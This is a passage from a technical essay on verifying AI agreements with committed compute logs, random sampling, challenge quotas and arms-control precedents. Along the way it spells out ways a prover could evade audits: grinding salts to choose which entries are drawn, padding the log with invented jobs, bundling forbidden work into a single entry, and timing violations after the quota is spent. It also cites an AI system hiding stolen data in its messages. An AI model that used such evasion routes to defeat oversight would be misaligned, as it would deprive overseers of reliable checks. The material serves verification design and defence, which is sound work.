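3. The day before the demonstration, at a time fixed in advance, everyone reads the same number from a public beacon.
4. Two parts of that number pick two entries from the secret list, and the state opens both.
5. The number's last bit decides which of the two silos the state will show.

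The worked example uses the University of Chile's randomness beacon, which draws on earthquake signals and data from Santiago's public transportation, among other sources. The beacon's number for 19:30 UTC on 17 June 2025 picks entries 142 and 138, and the last bit then selects entry 138, Silo D-96. Patton and Podvig consider the beacon neutral enough for most circumstances. They also suggest drand or the EuroMillions lottery.

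They argue that a day's notice is too short to empty a loaded silo. But they also estimate that removing the warheads would take several hours and removing the missile several more, so a well-prepared crew might empty the silo within a day. An AI log avoids this problem because its entries are already fixed when the beacon publishes its number.

Opening two entries is meant to catch a state that lists the same silo twice, but it rarely would. A state with 150 missiles in its silos would have only 150 empty ones, and could fill its list by entering 50 of them twice. Every silo it showed would be empty. The two opened entries would expose a duplicate about 0.25 percent of the time, which adds up to a chance of about 5 percent over ten years of demonstrations. Patton and Podvig acknowledge that the chance is small. Observers could do better by comparing all the entries opened over the years,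 but under the proposal the state can issue a new list whenever it likes.

Giving every silo its own fixed leaf, as the North Korean design does for every location, would prevent duplicates, but the draw might then select a loaded silo and reveal where a missile was. Even the original proposal reveals more than its stated 20 empty silos in ten years, since opening two entries each time could reveal up to 40.

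Its sample salts are also too short for real use. Each has ten digits, so there are about 3 × 10¹² combinations of silo and salt. If the state published full-length hashes, a rival computing a billion hashes a second could try every combination in 50 minutes and identify every empty silo on the list.

An AI developer could use a version of the duplicate trick by filling its log with thousands of invented harmless jobs, so that the draw seldom hits a real one. A verifier can make this less effective by drawing chip-hours instead of entries. The job in entry 20,417 used 416 chip-hours, so it would be 416 times as likely to be drawn as a job that used one. To distort this draw, the developer would have to claim many chip-hours for the invented jobs, and those claims would have to fit within the total that its machines could supply.

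### Why the root must not choose the entries

If the draw is computed from the root alone, the prover can influence which entries are opened. Although the root looks random, the prover can compute it before sending it, see which entries it would have to open, change a salt, and try again. This method would otherwise be simpler, because it needs no beacon or second message, and anyone could check the draw.

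In the toy log of four compute jobs, the prover can change which entry is opened by changing one salt. Suppose the rule is to divide the root by 4 and open the entry whose number is the remainder plus one. The root is 294, which leaves a remainder of 2, so the verifier would open entry 3, the job of 416 chip-hours. To avoid this, the prover changes the salt of entry 4 from 158 to 159. Leaf 4 becomes 414, the node above it 970, and the root 91. The remainder is now 3, so the verifier opens entry 4, a job of only 9 chip-hours. No job record has changed and every proof still works, so the verifier cannot tell that this was the prover's second attempt.

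In a large log with 1 percent bad entries, the chance that 300 openings miss all of them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about one in 20, so a prover needs about 20 tries to get a clean draw. With 3,000 openings the chance falls to about one in 10¹³, but this is less safe than it sounds because each try takes little computation. In a tree of about a million entries, changing one salt to get a new root means recomputing 21 hashes. Under the rule for positions given earlier, the prover then computes about 100 more, on average, before it reaches a bad entry and gives up on that root.

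The whole search would take about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ hashes. The hypothetical chip from the section on guessing, which computes 200 trillion hashes a second, would need about eight seconds if its designers adapted it to this task. A graphics card that computes a billion hashes a second would need 17 days, but an AI developer with 10,000 chips as fast as that card would finish in under three minutes. To make the search as hard as guessing a 128-bit salt, the verifier would have to open about 8,800 entries.

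Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, tried this attack on their own system, which checks a language model's work by proving only a sample of its steps. They falsified a value in a run of GPT-2, which made two of 25 steps wrong. A random sample of ten steps should catch this 65 percent of the time. When the commitment alone determined the sample, the attacker needed three attempts on average to avoid both bad steps, and at most 16 in any of 200 trials. Each attempt took about 12.5 milliseconds on a laptop.

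*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) takes random bits from a Merkle root, for example to set the order in which a model reads its training data. The method relies on the assumption that the hash function's output is perfectly random. Under that assumption each root is unpredictable, but a prover can still compute many roots and choose one, so the method is unsuitable for deciding which entries an inspector sees.

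A beacon prevents the prover from searching for a favorable selection only if the prover is held to one root. Karamuk and colleagues consider a dataset of 1,000 items, ten of them bad, from which the beacon picks 100. With a single commitment, the owner escapes detection with a probability of 0.35. If the owner secretly registers five versions and shows only the best result, the probability rises to 0.88. Their servers therefore accept only one commitment under each name. In an AI log, the date can serve as the name. Lim and Yong warn that a prover who can choose which past beacon number applies gains the same advantage.

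The owner might also abandon a draw it doesn't like, blame a server that failed to respond, and start again under a new name. In NoCherry the auditor therefore asks every server afterward what it registered, and any valid commitment it finds is binding. Under this strict rule, an honest owner can fail an audit when one server breaks down. In an AI agreement the verifiers could receive the roots directly, which would make a first attempt harder to hide. A root that arrived after 1 a.m. would still need a later beacon number, since its sender would already know the earlier one.

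### Challenges for cause

Random draws are unlikely to find a single entry. If one entry in a log of a million records a forbidden experiment, opening 300 at random has a 0.03 percent chance of finding it. A verifier whose informant knows the date and machine should be able to ask for the relevant entries directly.

To target particular entries, the verifier needs some idea of where things are in the log. The root and the count reveal only the log's date and size. Cankaya explains that with a network tap but no manifest, the verifier can at best challenge a range of hashes long enough to contain complete files. With a manifest, the verifier can target a type of object, such as a file download, although the label is only the prover's claim until someone challenges it.

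An agreement could let the verifier choose a category while the beacon chooses the entries within it. Suppose the manifest labels 3,000 of a day's 300,000 entries as training jobs. A draw of 300 entries from the whole log would include about three of them. If the verifier could assign 100 of its openings to training jobs, it would see about 100, without being able to single out the one with the most valuable code. The other 200 openings should still be drawn from the whole log. Otherwise the developer could keep a forbidden training run from being opened by labeling it a file backup.

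The agreement could also exclude some categories, such as customers' conversations or military work, from targeted challenges and leave them to the random draw. Entries would then be easier to hide if they were mislabeled as belonging to a protected category. To discourage this, the auditing environment could check randomly chosen entries in the category and report only whether their labels were correct.

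The prover will want a reason before it opens an entry of the verifier's choice. The North Korean design demands little, since the United States would only have to name a place it suspected. An AI agreement might ask for more, because almost any entry could hold a commercial secret. It could accept evidence such as:

- a report from an informant who names a project, a machine or an hour
- an opened entry that mentions a job or dataset missing from the log
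- chip-hours or network traffic that the logged jobs don't explain
- a released model that is much better than its logged training would suggest

Both sides can examine missing chip-hours or a missing dataset. An informant's report is harder to share because the details may reveal who wrote it. The verifier could show the report in confidence to a neutral panel, or it could send a salted hash of its written reason with the challenge and reveal the reason and salt to the panel later. The hash would prevent the verifier from inventing a reason after seeing the entry, though it could still have invented one beforehand.

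A request for one entry can endanger an informant even if the verifier gives no reason for it. If the verifier asks for entry 20,391 alone, the developer knows that somebody has mentioned the edit at 01:52, and few people may have known about it. The verifier could instead ask for everything between 01:30 and 02:30, nearly 90 entries at the sample log's pace. That would protect the informant better but use up far more challenges and expose much more of the developer's work.

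## How many entries must be opened to catch a violation?

If 1 percent of a log's entries record forbidden work, a verifier who opens 300 entries at random has a 95 percent chance of opening at least one that does. If the share is 0.1 percent, the verifier needs to open about 3,000 for the same chance. These numbers are the same for a log of a million entries and a log of a billion. But a forbidden project may fill only a hundred entries, and the verifier may open one of them without noticing anything wrong, so the chance of catching the project can be far lower.

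### The formula

Call the share of bad entries p. One random opening misses them with probability 1 − p, and n openings all miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of hitting at least one bad entry is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Cankaya gives the results for several sample sizes:

| Entries opened | Chance of finding a 1% share | Chance of finding a 0.1% share | Share that a clean result rules out with 95% confidence |
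|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% | above 2.95% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% | above 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% | above 0.30% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95.03% | above 0.10% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 99.995% | above 0.03% |

For small shares, the verifier needs about 3/p openings for a 95 percent chance and 4.6/p for a 99 percent chance.

The formula assumes that a random draw picks the entries after the prover has committed to them, and that inspectors recognize every bad entry they open. It also treats each opening as a fresh draw from the whole log, although a verifier would not open the same entry twice. Karamuk and colleagues give the exact version for a log of N entries, k of them bad:

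P = 1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The exact and simple formulas give similar results. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a training run with 200 recorded steps, ten of them bad, and an auditor who checks ten steps. The exact chance of catching at least one bad step is 40.9 percent, and the simple formula gives 40.1 percent.

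The size of the log barely affects the chance of catching a violation, because the chance that any one draw hits a bad entry depends only on the share of entries that are bad. If 1 percent of entries are bad, opening 300 at random catches at least one with 95.3 percent probability in a log of 10,000 entries and 95.1 percent probability in a log of a million.

Cankaya applies this to 200,000 chips that answer 17 billion requests a day. Another 100 chips could produce zero-knowledge proofs, which confirm the result of a computation without revealing its data, for about 11,000 of those requests, or one in 1.6 million. A day without a failed proof would give 95 percent confidence that at most 0.028 percent of the requests broke the rules, but that could still be nearly 5 million requests.

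The probability that the prover is complying after a clean result depends on what the verifier believed beforehand, so it is not necessarily 95 percent. Suppose the verifier thought there was a 20 percent chance that the prover was cheating in 1 percent of entries, and otherwise expected full compliance. After 300 clean openings, the chance of cheating falls to about 1 percent. If the verifier had started at 80 percent, the chance would still be 16 percent.

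### A few bad entries in a large log

If only one of 1,048,576 entries is bad, a verifier who opens 3,000 has a 0.29 percent chance of finding it. For a 95 percent chance, the verifier would have to open 95 percent of the log.

For violations this small, the chance of detection depends on the fraction of the log that the verifier opens. If that fraction is f and there are k bad entries, the chance of opening at least one of them is about 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that opening a tenth of a dataset catches at least one of fifty bad items more than 99 percent of the time, but catches a single bad item only 10 percent of the time. Log size therefore matters when the violation is a fixed number of entries, because the same 3,000 openings cover a smaller fraction of a larger log.

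If a forbidden project has 100 entries in a monthly log of 1,048,576, a verifier that opens 3,000 entries has a 25 percent chance of finding at least one of them. If the project adds another 100 entries every month and the verifier makes 3,000 new openings each time, the chance reaches 97 percent after twelve months. On average, the verifier would first find the project in its fourth month. A project that finishes in two months has a 56 percent chance of going undetected. The verifier can draw again from those two months, but that leaves fewer openings for newer records.

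Whether the bad entries are scattered or all come from the same afternoon doesn't matter when the verifier draws single entries, but it matters a lot when the verifier opens blocks. If the verifier opens 30 blocks of 100 consecutive entries, again 3,000 in total, and the forbidden project fills exactly one block, the chance of finding the project falls from 25 percent with single entries to 0.29 percent.

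The prover could get the same result by recording the whole project as one long agent session and splitting its ordinary work into short entries, which would leave one bad entry to find instead of 100. An agreement would therefore need to set how much activity one entry may cover. Cankaya also favors fine-grained records because each check then takes fewer resources and may reveal just as much.

### Bad entries that look harmless

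An inspector who opens only entry 20,417 sees routine work, because the new training method is in entry 20,391, which the draw probably didn't pick. If inspectors recognize an opened bad entry with probability r, each opening succeeds with probability rp, and the formula becomes

P = 1 − (1 − rp)ⁿ

For a log in which 1 percent of entries are bad:

| Recognition rate r | Chance of detection with 300 openings | Openings needed for 95% |
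|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95.1% | 299 |
| 50% | 77.8% | 598 |
| 10% | 25.9% | 2,995 |
| 1% | 3.0% | 29,956 |

*Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) includes a similar factor in a plan for finding nuclear warheads on satellites, to account for the possibility that an inspection may fail to recognize a warhead that is there. A detector's reliability can be measured in a laboratory, but inspectors' reliability at recognizing forbidden AI research would be much harder to measure because the prover can keep inventing new disguises.

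More openings help only if the inspectors' mistakes are independent of each other. Suppose the screening software always recognizes half of all forbidden training methods and never recognizes the other half. If a project uses one forbidden method and the verifier doesn't know which, the chance of catching it can't rise above 50 percent until the software improves, even if the verifier opens the whole log.

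The agreement could also require the prover to produce related records with each drawn entry. For example, the prover might have to produce the latest changes to a training job's code along with the job's entry, so that the inspector sees them together. This raises the recognition rate but exposes more of the developer's work.

Re-running a computation can also raise the chance of detection because one challenge can check several steps. In the design by Xia and colleagues, the auditor checks a chosen training step by starting from the last saved copy of the model and repeating every step up to that one, so the auditor also notices a bad step in between. If the developer saves a copy every ten steps, one bad step can cause up to ten different challenges to fail.

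### Drawing chip-hours instead of entries

A prover can lower p by adding harmless entries, but drawing entries in proportion to their chip-hours limits the effect. Suppose the 10,000-chip cluster supplies 240,000 chip-hours a day and its daily log has 100,000 entries, ten of which are forbidden jobs of 240 chip-hours each. These jobs account for 1 percent of the chip-hours but only 0.01 percent of the entries. Opening 300 entries at random gives the verifier a 3 percent chance of finding at least one of them, and reaching 95 percent would take about 26,000 openings.

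If the verifier instead draws 300 chip-hours and opens the job that used each one, the probability of catching a violation is 95 percent. Splitting the forbidden jobs into smaller ones doesn't help the prover, as long as inspectors can still recognize the pieces. The verifier may need fewer than 300 openings, since a large job can be drawn more than once.

This method often misses small experiments. With 300 draws, the verifier has only a 21 percent chance of finding an experiment that uses eight chips all day, or 0.08 percent of the chip-hours. It would never draw an edit like entry 20,391. The verifier could draw half its sample by chip-hours and half by entries, but unless it doubled the number of draws, its chance of finding the ten forbidden jobs would fall from 95 to 78 percent.

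Experiments by Xia and colleagues show why it would be risky to draw only from the entries that seem most suspicious. They ranked the steps of a training run by how unusual the reported figures looked, then took extra samples from the top of the list. When the violation was a changed learning rate, this cut the median audit time by 49 or 67 percent, depending on the setup. When the violation was skipped updates that did not look unusual, the audit took 38 percent longer than with uniform sampling. They chose the number of checks using their knowledge of where the violations were, which a real auditor would not have.

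### A Merkle tree that adds up the chip-hours

To check a draw by chip-hours, the verifier has to know where each job falls in the day's total. The prover can make this possible by storing a sum next to each hash in the Merkle tree. The version here is an illustration and does not come from any of the AI proposals. Each node is

node = H(0x01, left hash, left sum, right hash, right sum)

and its own sum is the two sums added together. The prover signs the total along with the root.

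The toy log from earlier has jobs of 120, 48, 416 and 9 chip-hours, so its total is 593. Numbering the chip-hours from 0 gives each job a range:

| Entry | Chip-hours | Range | Chance per draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 0–119 | 20.2% |
| 2 | 48 | 120–167 | 8.1% |
| 3 | 416 | 168–583 | 70.2% |
| 4 | 9 | 584–592 | 1.5% |

Suppose the random number is 300, which falls in entry 3. The prover opens that entry, which records 416 chip-hours, and supplies the hash of leaf 4, with its sum of 9, and the hash of the node over leaves 1 and 2, with its sum of 168. The verifier recomputes the root and checks that 416 + 9 = 425 and 168 + 425 = 593. Since 168 chip-hours come before entry 3, its range runs from 168 to 583, which includes 300.

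Each node must include its two children's sums separately. If the node over entries 3 and 4 covered only their total, the prover could falsely set that total to 416. It could then claim that entry 4 had used nothing when opening entry 3, and that entry 3 had used 407 when opening entry 4, and both openings would pass. The verifier must also reject negative sums, which a prover could use to cancel out a large job.

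In a log of 1,048,576 entries, the sums add 160 bytes to each 640-byte inclusion proof. The loss of secrecy is a bigger drawback. Opening entry 3 reveals that entry 4 used exactly 9 chip-hours and that the first two jobs together used 168. A salt hides what those jobs were but not these numbers. In the larger log, every opening would reveal 20 such sums, including the exact size of one neighboring job. Shuffling the entries first would make the sums less informative, because they would mix unrelated jobs.

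The signed total also shows how busy the cluster was that day. The developer can avoid this by logging idle time as entries too, so that the total is always 240,000. A fixed total makes it harder to lie about a job's size. If the developer records a forbidden job of 240 chip-hours as using only one, it has to add the other 239 to its idle time or to harmless jobs, where a check might find them.

### Does the risk of detection deter cheating?

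Even a modest chance of detection may deter a prover that has a lot to lose. Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, describe parties that are willing to cheat but not to get caught, as is common in business and diplomacy. Their cryptographic protocols guarantee that the honest party detects an attempt to cheat with at least a certain probability, called the deterrence factor. In one protocol, a party prepares several scrambled copies of a computation and the other party opens all but one to check them. Ten copies can give a deterrence factor of about 90 percent.

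Aumann and Lindell accept that a cheater will weigh this risk against the benefits. Cankaya states the condition for deterrence as an inequality:

chance of detection × penalty > gain

At a 95 percent chance of detection, the penalty has to be only slightly larger than the gain. At 25 percent, the chance for the 100-entry project in its first month, it has to be four times the gain. At 0.29 percent, the chance for the single bad entry, it has to be about 350 times.

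The inequality assumes that the cheater keeps its gain after the verifier catches it. Aumann and Lindell point out that bank robbers would be less deterred if they could keep the money, and their strictest definition requires that a cheater who is caught learns nothing. An AI agreement can't meet that definition, because an inspector can't make a developer forget that a training method works.

A small violation can also be as valuable as a large one, since a useful innovation may need only a handful of chips. A developer could choose the few experiments with the largest expected gain and hope that the draw misses them. It could also look for a way around the log. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that a rational prover picks the route where it is least likely to get caught, so a verification system detects violations about as well as its weakest part. If the prover has a secret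 data center that the verifier has a 10 percent chance of finding, opening more entries at the declared sites does little to deter cheating at the secret one.

The size of the penalty is a political question that cryptography papers mostly leave open. *Perfectly Secure Message Transmission against Rational Adversaries* (2020) notes that Aumann and Lindell's approach does not consider what happens after detection. *Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Computing* (2023) says the model assumes that a financial or reputational penalty is enough. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a design for auditing outsourced AI training, assumes that one detection permanently destroys trust. Under that assumption, if a provider falsified 100 of 1,000 blocks, a customer who checked ten at random would have a 65 percent chance of detecting it and ending the relationship.

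States, unlike customers who can change providers, have to keep dealing with each other. If the only penalty is that the other side leaves the agreement, a state that plans to leave anyway has little to fear. When the penalty is smaller than the gain from cheating, even opening every entry won't deter it, because the chance of detection can't exceed 100 percent.

Other states may also refuse to impose a penalty unless they can see the evidence. In the original covert model, an honest party could detect cheating but not prove it to anyone else. *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015) builds on a later version, by Asharov and Orlandi, that produces a proof any third party can check. *MPC-Friendly Commitments for Publicly Verifiable Covert Security* (2021) adds the formal requirement that nobody can frame an honest party with such a proof. A committed log partly meets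 both requirements, because a bad entry opens under a root that only the prover could have signed. But showing the entry to other states reveals its confidential contents.

### False alarms

An honest prover can also fail a check. Cankaya mentions cosmic rays, which can flip a bit in a computer's memory, and software that gives the wrong result in an unusual case. Under Aumann and Lindell's protocols, a party can be accused only if it cheated, but inspectors who judge the purpose of a piece of code can't guarantee the same.

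Opening more entries raises the chance of a false alarm in the same way that it raises the chance of detection. If one harmless entry in 1,000 looks like a violation, 3,000 openings a month will produce at least one false alarm in 95 percent of months. A prover whose log also contains 0.1 percent bad entries would trigger an alarm in 99.75 percent of months. If every alarm led to the same penalty, cheating would raise the monthly chance of a penalty by less than five percentage points, so the penalty would have to be about 21 times the gain to deter it.

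The verifier can't simply ignore alarms either. Cankaya warns that deterrence weakens if a cheater can plausibly blame a malfunction, but also that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every technical fault as a violation. Both sides would therefore have to test the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are typical and what causes them.

A second check of every alarm can greatly reduce the honest prover's risk. If the second check also wrongly flags one harmless entry in 1,000, and its errors are independent of the first check's, only one harmless entry in a million fails both. The risk then falls to 0.3 percent a month, or 3.5 percent over a year of 36,000 openings. Running the same software twice would not achieve this, because it would probably repeat its mistakes.

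Alternatively, the verifier could wait for a pattern before accusing anyone. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) considers an AI system that hides stolen data in 1 percent of its messages. To find one such message with 99 percent probability, the verifier has to check 460 messages. If it needs to find 100 such messages to establish that something is wrong, the number rises to 12,460.

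## How should the quota of challenges be set?

The quota has to be large enough for the verifier to catch the violations that matter and small enough for the prover to keep most of its secrets. Sometimes no number meets both conditions, and the two sides then have to protect opened entries better or accept a lower chance of detection. No AI agreement has set such a quota. The precedents come from treaties on missiles and chemical weapons, and we can use game theory to understand what happens when a cheater can see how many challenges are left.

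Without a limit, the verifier could challenge one entry after another until it had read the whole log. Openings also take work, but not much. If 300 challenges a month each meant re-running 11 chip-hours of a training job, the 10,000-chip cluster from the earlier examples would spend 0.05 percent of its time on them. Re-running 300 jobs the size of entry 20,417 in full would take 1.7 percent. For most developers, the need for secrecy probably limits the quota more than the computing time does.

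### The verifier's minimum and the prover's maximum

Suppose the log receives a million entries a month, and the developer considers 0.5 percent of them sensitive because they contain material like the eleven lines in entry 20,391. Opening 400 entries at random would expose two sensitive ones on average. If the developer will accept an average of at most two a month, it can agree to no more than 400 openings a month.

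The verifier's minimum follows from the sampling arithmetic, which requires about 3/p openings for a 95 percent chance of catching a violation that fills a share p of the log. Write s for the share of sensitive entries and E for the number the developer is willing to expose. The quota n has to satisfy

3/p ≤ n ≤ E/s

A verifier worried about violations that make up 1 percent of the log needs about 300 openings, so any quota from 300 to 400 suits both sides. If it is worried about violations that make up 0.1 percent, it needs about 3,000 openings. That would expose 15 sensitive entries a month, and no quota would suit both sides.

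Better protection of opened entries can close the gap. If inspectors could judge nine in ten sensitive entries without the secrets leaving the auditing environment, the developer could accept up to 4,000 challenges. But a flaw in that environment could leak every entry that passes through it, so the developer may not trust an estimate that only one in ten secrets would get out on average.

If the violation continues, the verifier can also spread its openings over several months. At 300 a month, it reaches 3,000 in ten months, and the developer exposes at most 1.5 sensitive entries a month on average. Or the verifier could accept a 33 percent chance of detection each month with 400 openings, but the penalty would then have to be just over three times the gain from cheating to deter it.

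Some months will be worse than average. With 400 openings a month, about one month in 60 exposes six or more sensitive entries. But random draws are unlikely to expose a single valuable secret, for the same reason that they are unlikely to find a single bad entry. If the developer has one entry it must keep secret, 400 random openings a month will expose it with a probability of about 0.5 percent a year.

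Unlike a random opening, a challenge for cause lets the verifier pick the entry it most wants to read, so the developer should assume that each one exposes a sensitive entry. If the developer accepts two exposures a month and 300 random openings already use up 1.5 of them, there is room for one challenge for cause every two months.

Both sides have reasons to exaggerate. The developer could argue for a maximum of 40 openings instead of 400 by claiming that 5 percent of its entries are sensitive. The verifier can't check that claim without reading the entries, and it can overstate its own needs just as easily.

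Negotiators can lose a large part of an agreement when they disagree over numbers. The United States and the Soviet Union first discussed a ban on all nuclear tests, but could not agree on how many on-site inspections to allow, as Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues recount in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026). The 1963 treaty banned tests only in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where each side could monitor them with its own satellites and sensors. It provided for no inspections and left underground testing legal.

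### How missile treaties set the number

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, gave each side 18 inspections a year. It had expired without a replacement by April 2026. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, written for the US Senate, describes two separate allowances. Each side could make ten Type One inspections, at bases for missiles, submarines and bombers that were ready for use, and eight Type Two inspections, which mostly covered weapons in storage, under repair, or already converted or eliminated.

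During a Type One inspection under New START, inspectors at a missile or submarine base could choose one missile and count its warheads. If they chose at random and one missile in 100 carried more warheads than declared, ten inspections would have had about a 10 percent chance of finding one. If one in ten did, the chance would have been 65 percent. The treaty therefore accepted a far lower chance of detection than the 95 percent in the AI examples. Each side also had satellites, regular notifications and a shared database to compare with what its inspectors saw.

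START I, the predecessor to New START, allowed 28 short-notice inspections of four types. New START allowed 18, but the Union of Concerned Scientists explains in *Verification of New START* that a Type One inspection combined two of the older types, an update of the declared data and a count of warheads. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation therefore treats the 18 inspections as equivalent to 28. It notes that they had to cover 35 Russian sites, whereas START I covered 70 sites in four countries, and quotes Admiral Mullen's claim that New START provided almost twice as many inspections per facility. The unadjusted number of inspections per site rose only from 0.40 to 0.51, so the claim seems to depend on counting each combined inspection as more than one.

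The parties to an AI agreement could have the same argument. A challenge that produces one log entry is much narrower than one that also produces the related code changes and a re-run of the job. Negotiators would have to define what counts as one opening for a quota of 300 to have a clear meaning.

Some agreements tie the number of inspections to how much there is to inspect. The Treaty on Conventional Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in 1990, based the number of inspections a state had to accept on how many military sites and units it declared. START I set a percentage for inspections after exercises in which mobile missiles left their bases. According to an analysis published by the Federation of American Scientists, the inspecting side could choose at random up to 40 percent of the bases involved, with at least one for each type of missile that took part.

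### Who may ask, and who may refuse

Under New START, the inspecting side chose the site by itself and named it within four hours of landing. The host then had an hour to stop relevant weapons from leaving. The host could temporarily exempt a facility in exceptional circumstances, such as when an air base was supporting a military operation or had suffered a natural disaster, but it had to explain why through diplomatic channels.

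A developer might want a similar exemption while its cluster handles a military emergency. Because the log is already fixed, a delay would be less risky than at a missile base, where trucks can remove missiles in the meantime. The exemption would still need an end date, and the developer would have to keep the entries until then.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host country cannot refuse a challenge inspection. The inspection goes ahead unless the convention's Executive Council votes within 12 hours, by a three-quarters majority, to stop it as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Scher suggests the opposite default as one option for searches in an AI agreement, with an international judge having to approve each warrant. The host country would have to consent to the judge's appointment, so it could delay or weaken the system by rejecting candidates.

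No state has used its right to a challenge inspection, but the right may still deter violations, because a government that wants to make chemical weapons has to plan for inspectors arriving at any site on short notice. Edward Warner, who represented the US defense secretary in the New START talks, made a similar argument to senators about routine inspections. He said each side would know that the other could uncover discrepancies between its reports and reality, according to *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start* in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

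But a right that goes unused can also lapse in practice. Requesting an inspection amounts to accusing another government, which may be embarrassing if the inspectors find nothing. The longer governments wait, the more dramatic the first request becomes, and the fewer officials have experience of handling one. The lack of requests could therefore mean that deterrence is working or that governments are afraid to use the right.

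Routine inspections avoid this problem because they involve no accusation. According to the State Department's table *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*, by October 2012 the United States had used 14 of its 18 inspections for that treaty year and Russia had used 12. An AI agreement could get some of the same benefit if the verifier made at least a few challenges for cause every year. The developer would then have less reason to treat each challenge as a crisis, and both sides would stay in practice.

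### Waiting until the quota runs out

The State Department's table also showed that the United States had only one Type One inspection left, with about four months of the treaty year to go. If it had used that inspection in November, Russia could have been sure that there would be no more Type One inspections until February.

Melvin Dresher analyzed this kind of problem in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962). In his model, an inspector may examine a fixed number of items or events, such as weapons from an assembly line or tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) explains and generalizes the model. The model divides time into periods, and the violator can count the inspector's visits. An inspection always detects a violation committed in the same period but never detects an earlier one.

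In the smallest interesting case, there are two months and one inspection. The violator gains 1 from a successful violation and loses 1 if caught, so its results are:

| | Violate in month 1 | Wait and see |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits in month 1 | −1 (caught) | +1 (violates freely in month 2) |
| Inspector saves the visit | +1 (succeeds) | 0 (stays legal) |

The violator waits if the inspector always visits in the first month, and acts at once if the inspector always saves the visit. The inspector does best by visiting in the first month with a probability of one third. A violator who acts at once then gets −1 a third of the time and +1 otherwise, and one who waits gets +1 a third of the time and 0 otherwise, so both average 1/3.

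For longer games, von Stengel solves the model recursively, treating what remains after each period as a smaller game of the same kind. With n periods and m inspections left, and a penalty of b times the gain, the inspector should visit now with probability

s(n − 1, m − 1) / s(n, m), where s(n, m) = Σ C(n, i) bᵐ⁻ⁱ for i from 0 to m

If a caught violator loses only the chance to continue (b = 0), this formula reduces to m/n. With three inspections in 12 months, the inspector then visits in January with a probability of 25 percent. If the penalty is ten times the gain, the probability falls to 9 percent, because an inspection held in reserve continues to deter violations.

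| Penalty, as a multiple of the gain | Chance of a visit in January | Violator's expected profit, as a share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 75% |
| 1 | 22% | 55% |
| 10 | 9% | 5% |

These figures assume a single intended violation. The violator's expected profit shrinks as the penalty grows, but it never reaches zero while there are fewer inspections than periods, because the inspector may run out of inspections before the last period. The inspector's best schedule depends only on the number of inspections and periods left and on the relative size of the penalty. It works equally well if the inspector does not know how many violations it has missed.

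Von Stengel also considers an inspector who can commit to these odds in advance, an idea he traces to Michael Maschler's work in the 1960s. In that case, the violator obeys the rules until no inspections remain, then breaks them. In an AI agreement, a randomness beacon could make the commitment credible if its output determined each month whether the verifier uses an inspection.

Random draws from a log can avoid most of this difficulty. If the beacon picks ten entries from every day's log, some entries are opened for every day, and the verifier can't use up December's share in June. Challenges for cause are more vulnerable, because the developer responds to each one and knows exactly how many are left. A verifier that has used its sixth and last challenge of the year in August can't act on an informant's report in September, unless the agreement lets next year's challenges cover earlier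 entries.

### Reaching back to earlier periods

A committed log removes the assumption that an inspection finds only current violations. If the inspector in the two-month game can open the first month's entries during the second, it can save its visit until both months are over and check them together, so waiting no longer helps the violator. This still assumes that the log records every violation and that the inspector recognizes each one.

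In the year-long example, the developer may start a forbidden experiment in September, knowing that no challenges for cause remain. In January the quota renews, and the verifier can demand the September entries that the informant described. But the developer can use the results in the meantime. Von Stengel's model likewise lets a violator keep its earlier gains when an inspector catches it later. If a released model already uses the experiment's method by January, detecting the violation then may be too late to undo the advantage.

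Challenging older logs doesn't increase the number of entries the verifier can open. Suppose the developer keeps records for 24 months, and the verifier spreads its 300 monthly openings evenly over the 24 monthly logs. Each log then gets 12 or 13 openings a month, which add up to 300 over two years, the same total as if the verifier had used one month's full quota on that log. But the average wait before an opening is about a year. The verifier could use 200 openings for the newest month and spread the other 100 over older logs. This would catch most violations fairly quickly, and the developer could never assume that an old entry was safe.

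Opening older entries may also do the developer less harm. A training method that is valuable today may be common knowledge in two years. If half of the sensitive entries lose their value within a year, the developer could accept twice as many openings from logs older than that. Pavel Podvig and Joseph Rodgers proposed a similar delay for nuclear material in 2017. Under their plan, called "deferred verification," states would make binding declarations of all their fissile material, including the material inside weapons (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, *Projects on Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, 2025).

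The retention period limits how far back a challenge can reach. If developers may delete entries after 90 days, a violator only has to avoid a challenge to the incriminating entries for that long. A similar problem arises when the agreement ends. In its last month, a violator can again wait until the quota is spent, because there will be no later quota to use on that month's entries. The agreement could require developers to keep their entries for two years after it expires and to continue answering challenges about them, though a state that leaves in anger might refuse.

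### Rules for using the quota

Most rules for dividing or adjusting a quota are inferences from other treaties or from the arithmetic, rather than proposals for AI logs.

| Rule | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Separate allowances for random and for-cause challenges | Inferred from New START's two inspection types |
| Allowances by category | Cankaya describes targeting by type of object, but the numerical limit is inferred |
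| Allowance based on computing power | Inferred from the CFE Treaty and START I |
| Challenges to older records | Cankaya proposes rechecking them, but the quota for doing so is inferred |
| Carry-over of unused challenges | Inferred from inspection games |
| More challenges after a failed opening | Inferred from New START's rule on undeclared missiles |
| Equal numbers for unequal parties | Inferred from New START |

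The allowances for random and for-cause challenges should not be interchangeable. If the verifier could convert its 300 random openings into targeted ones, it could expose 300 sensitive entries instead of an average of 1.5.

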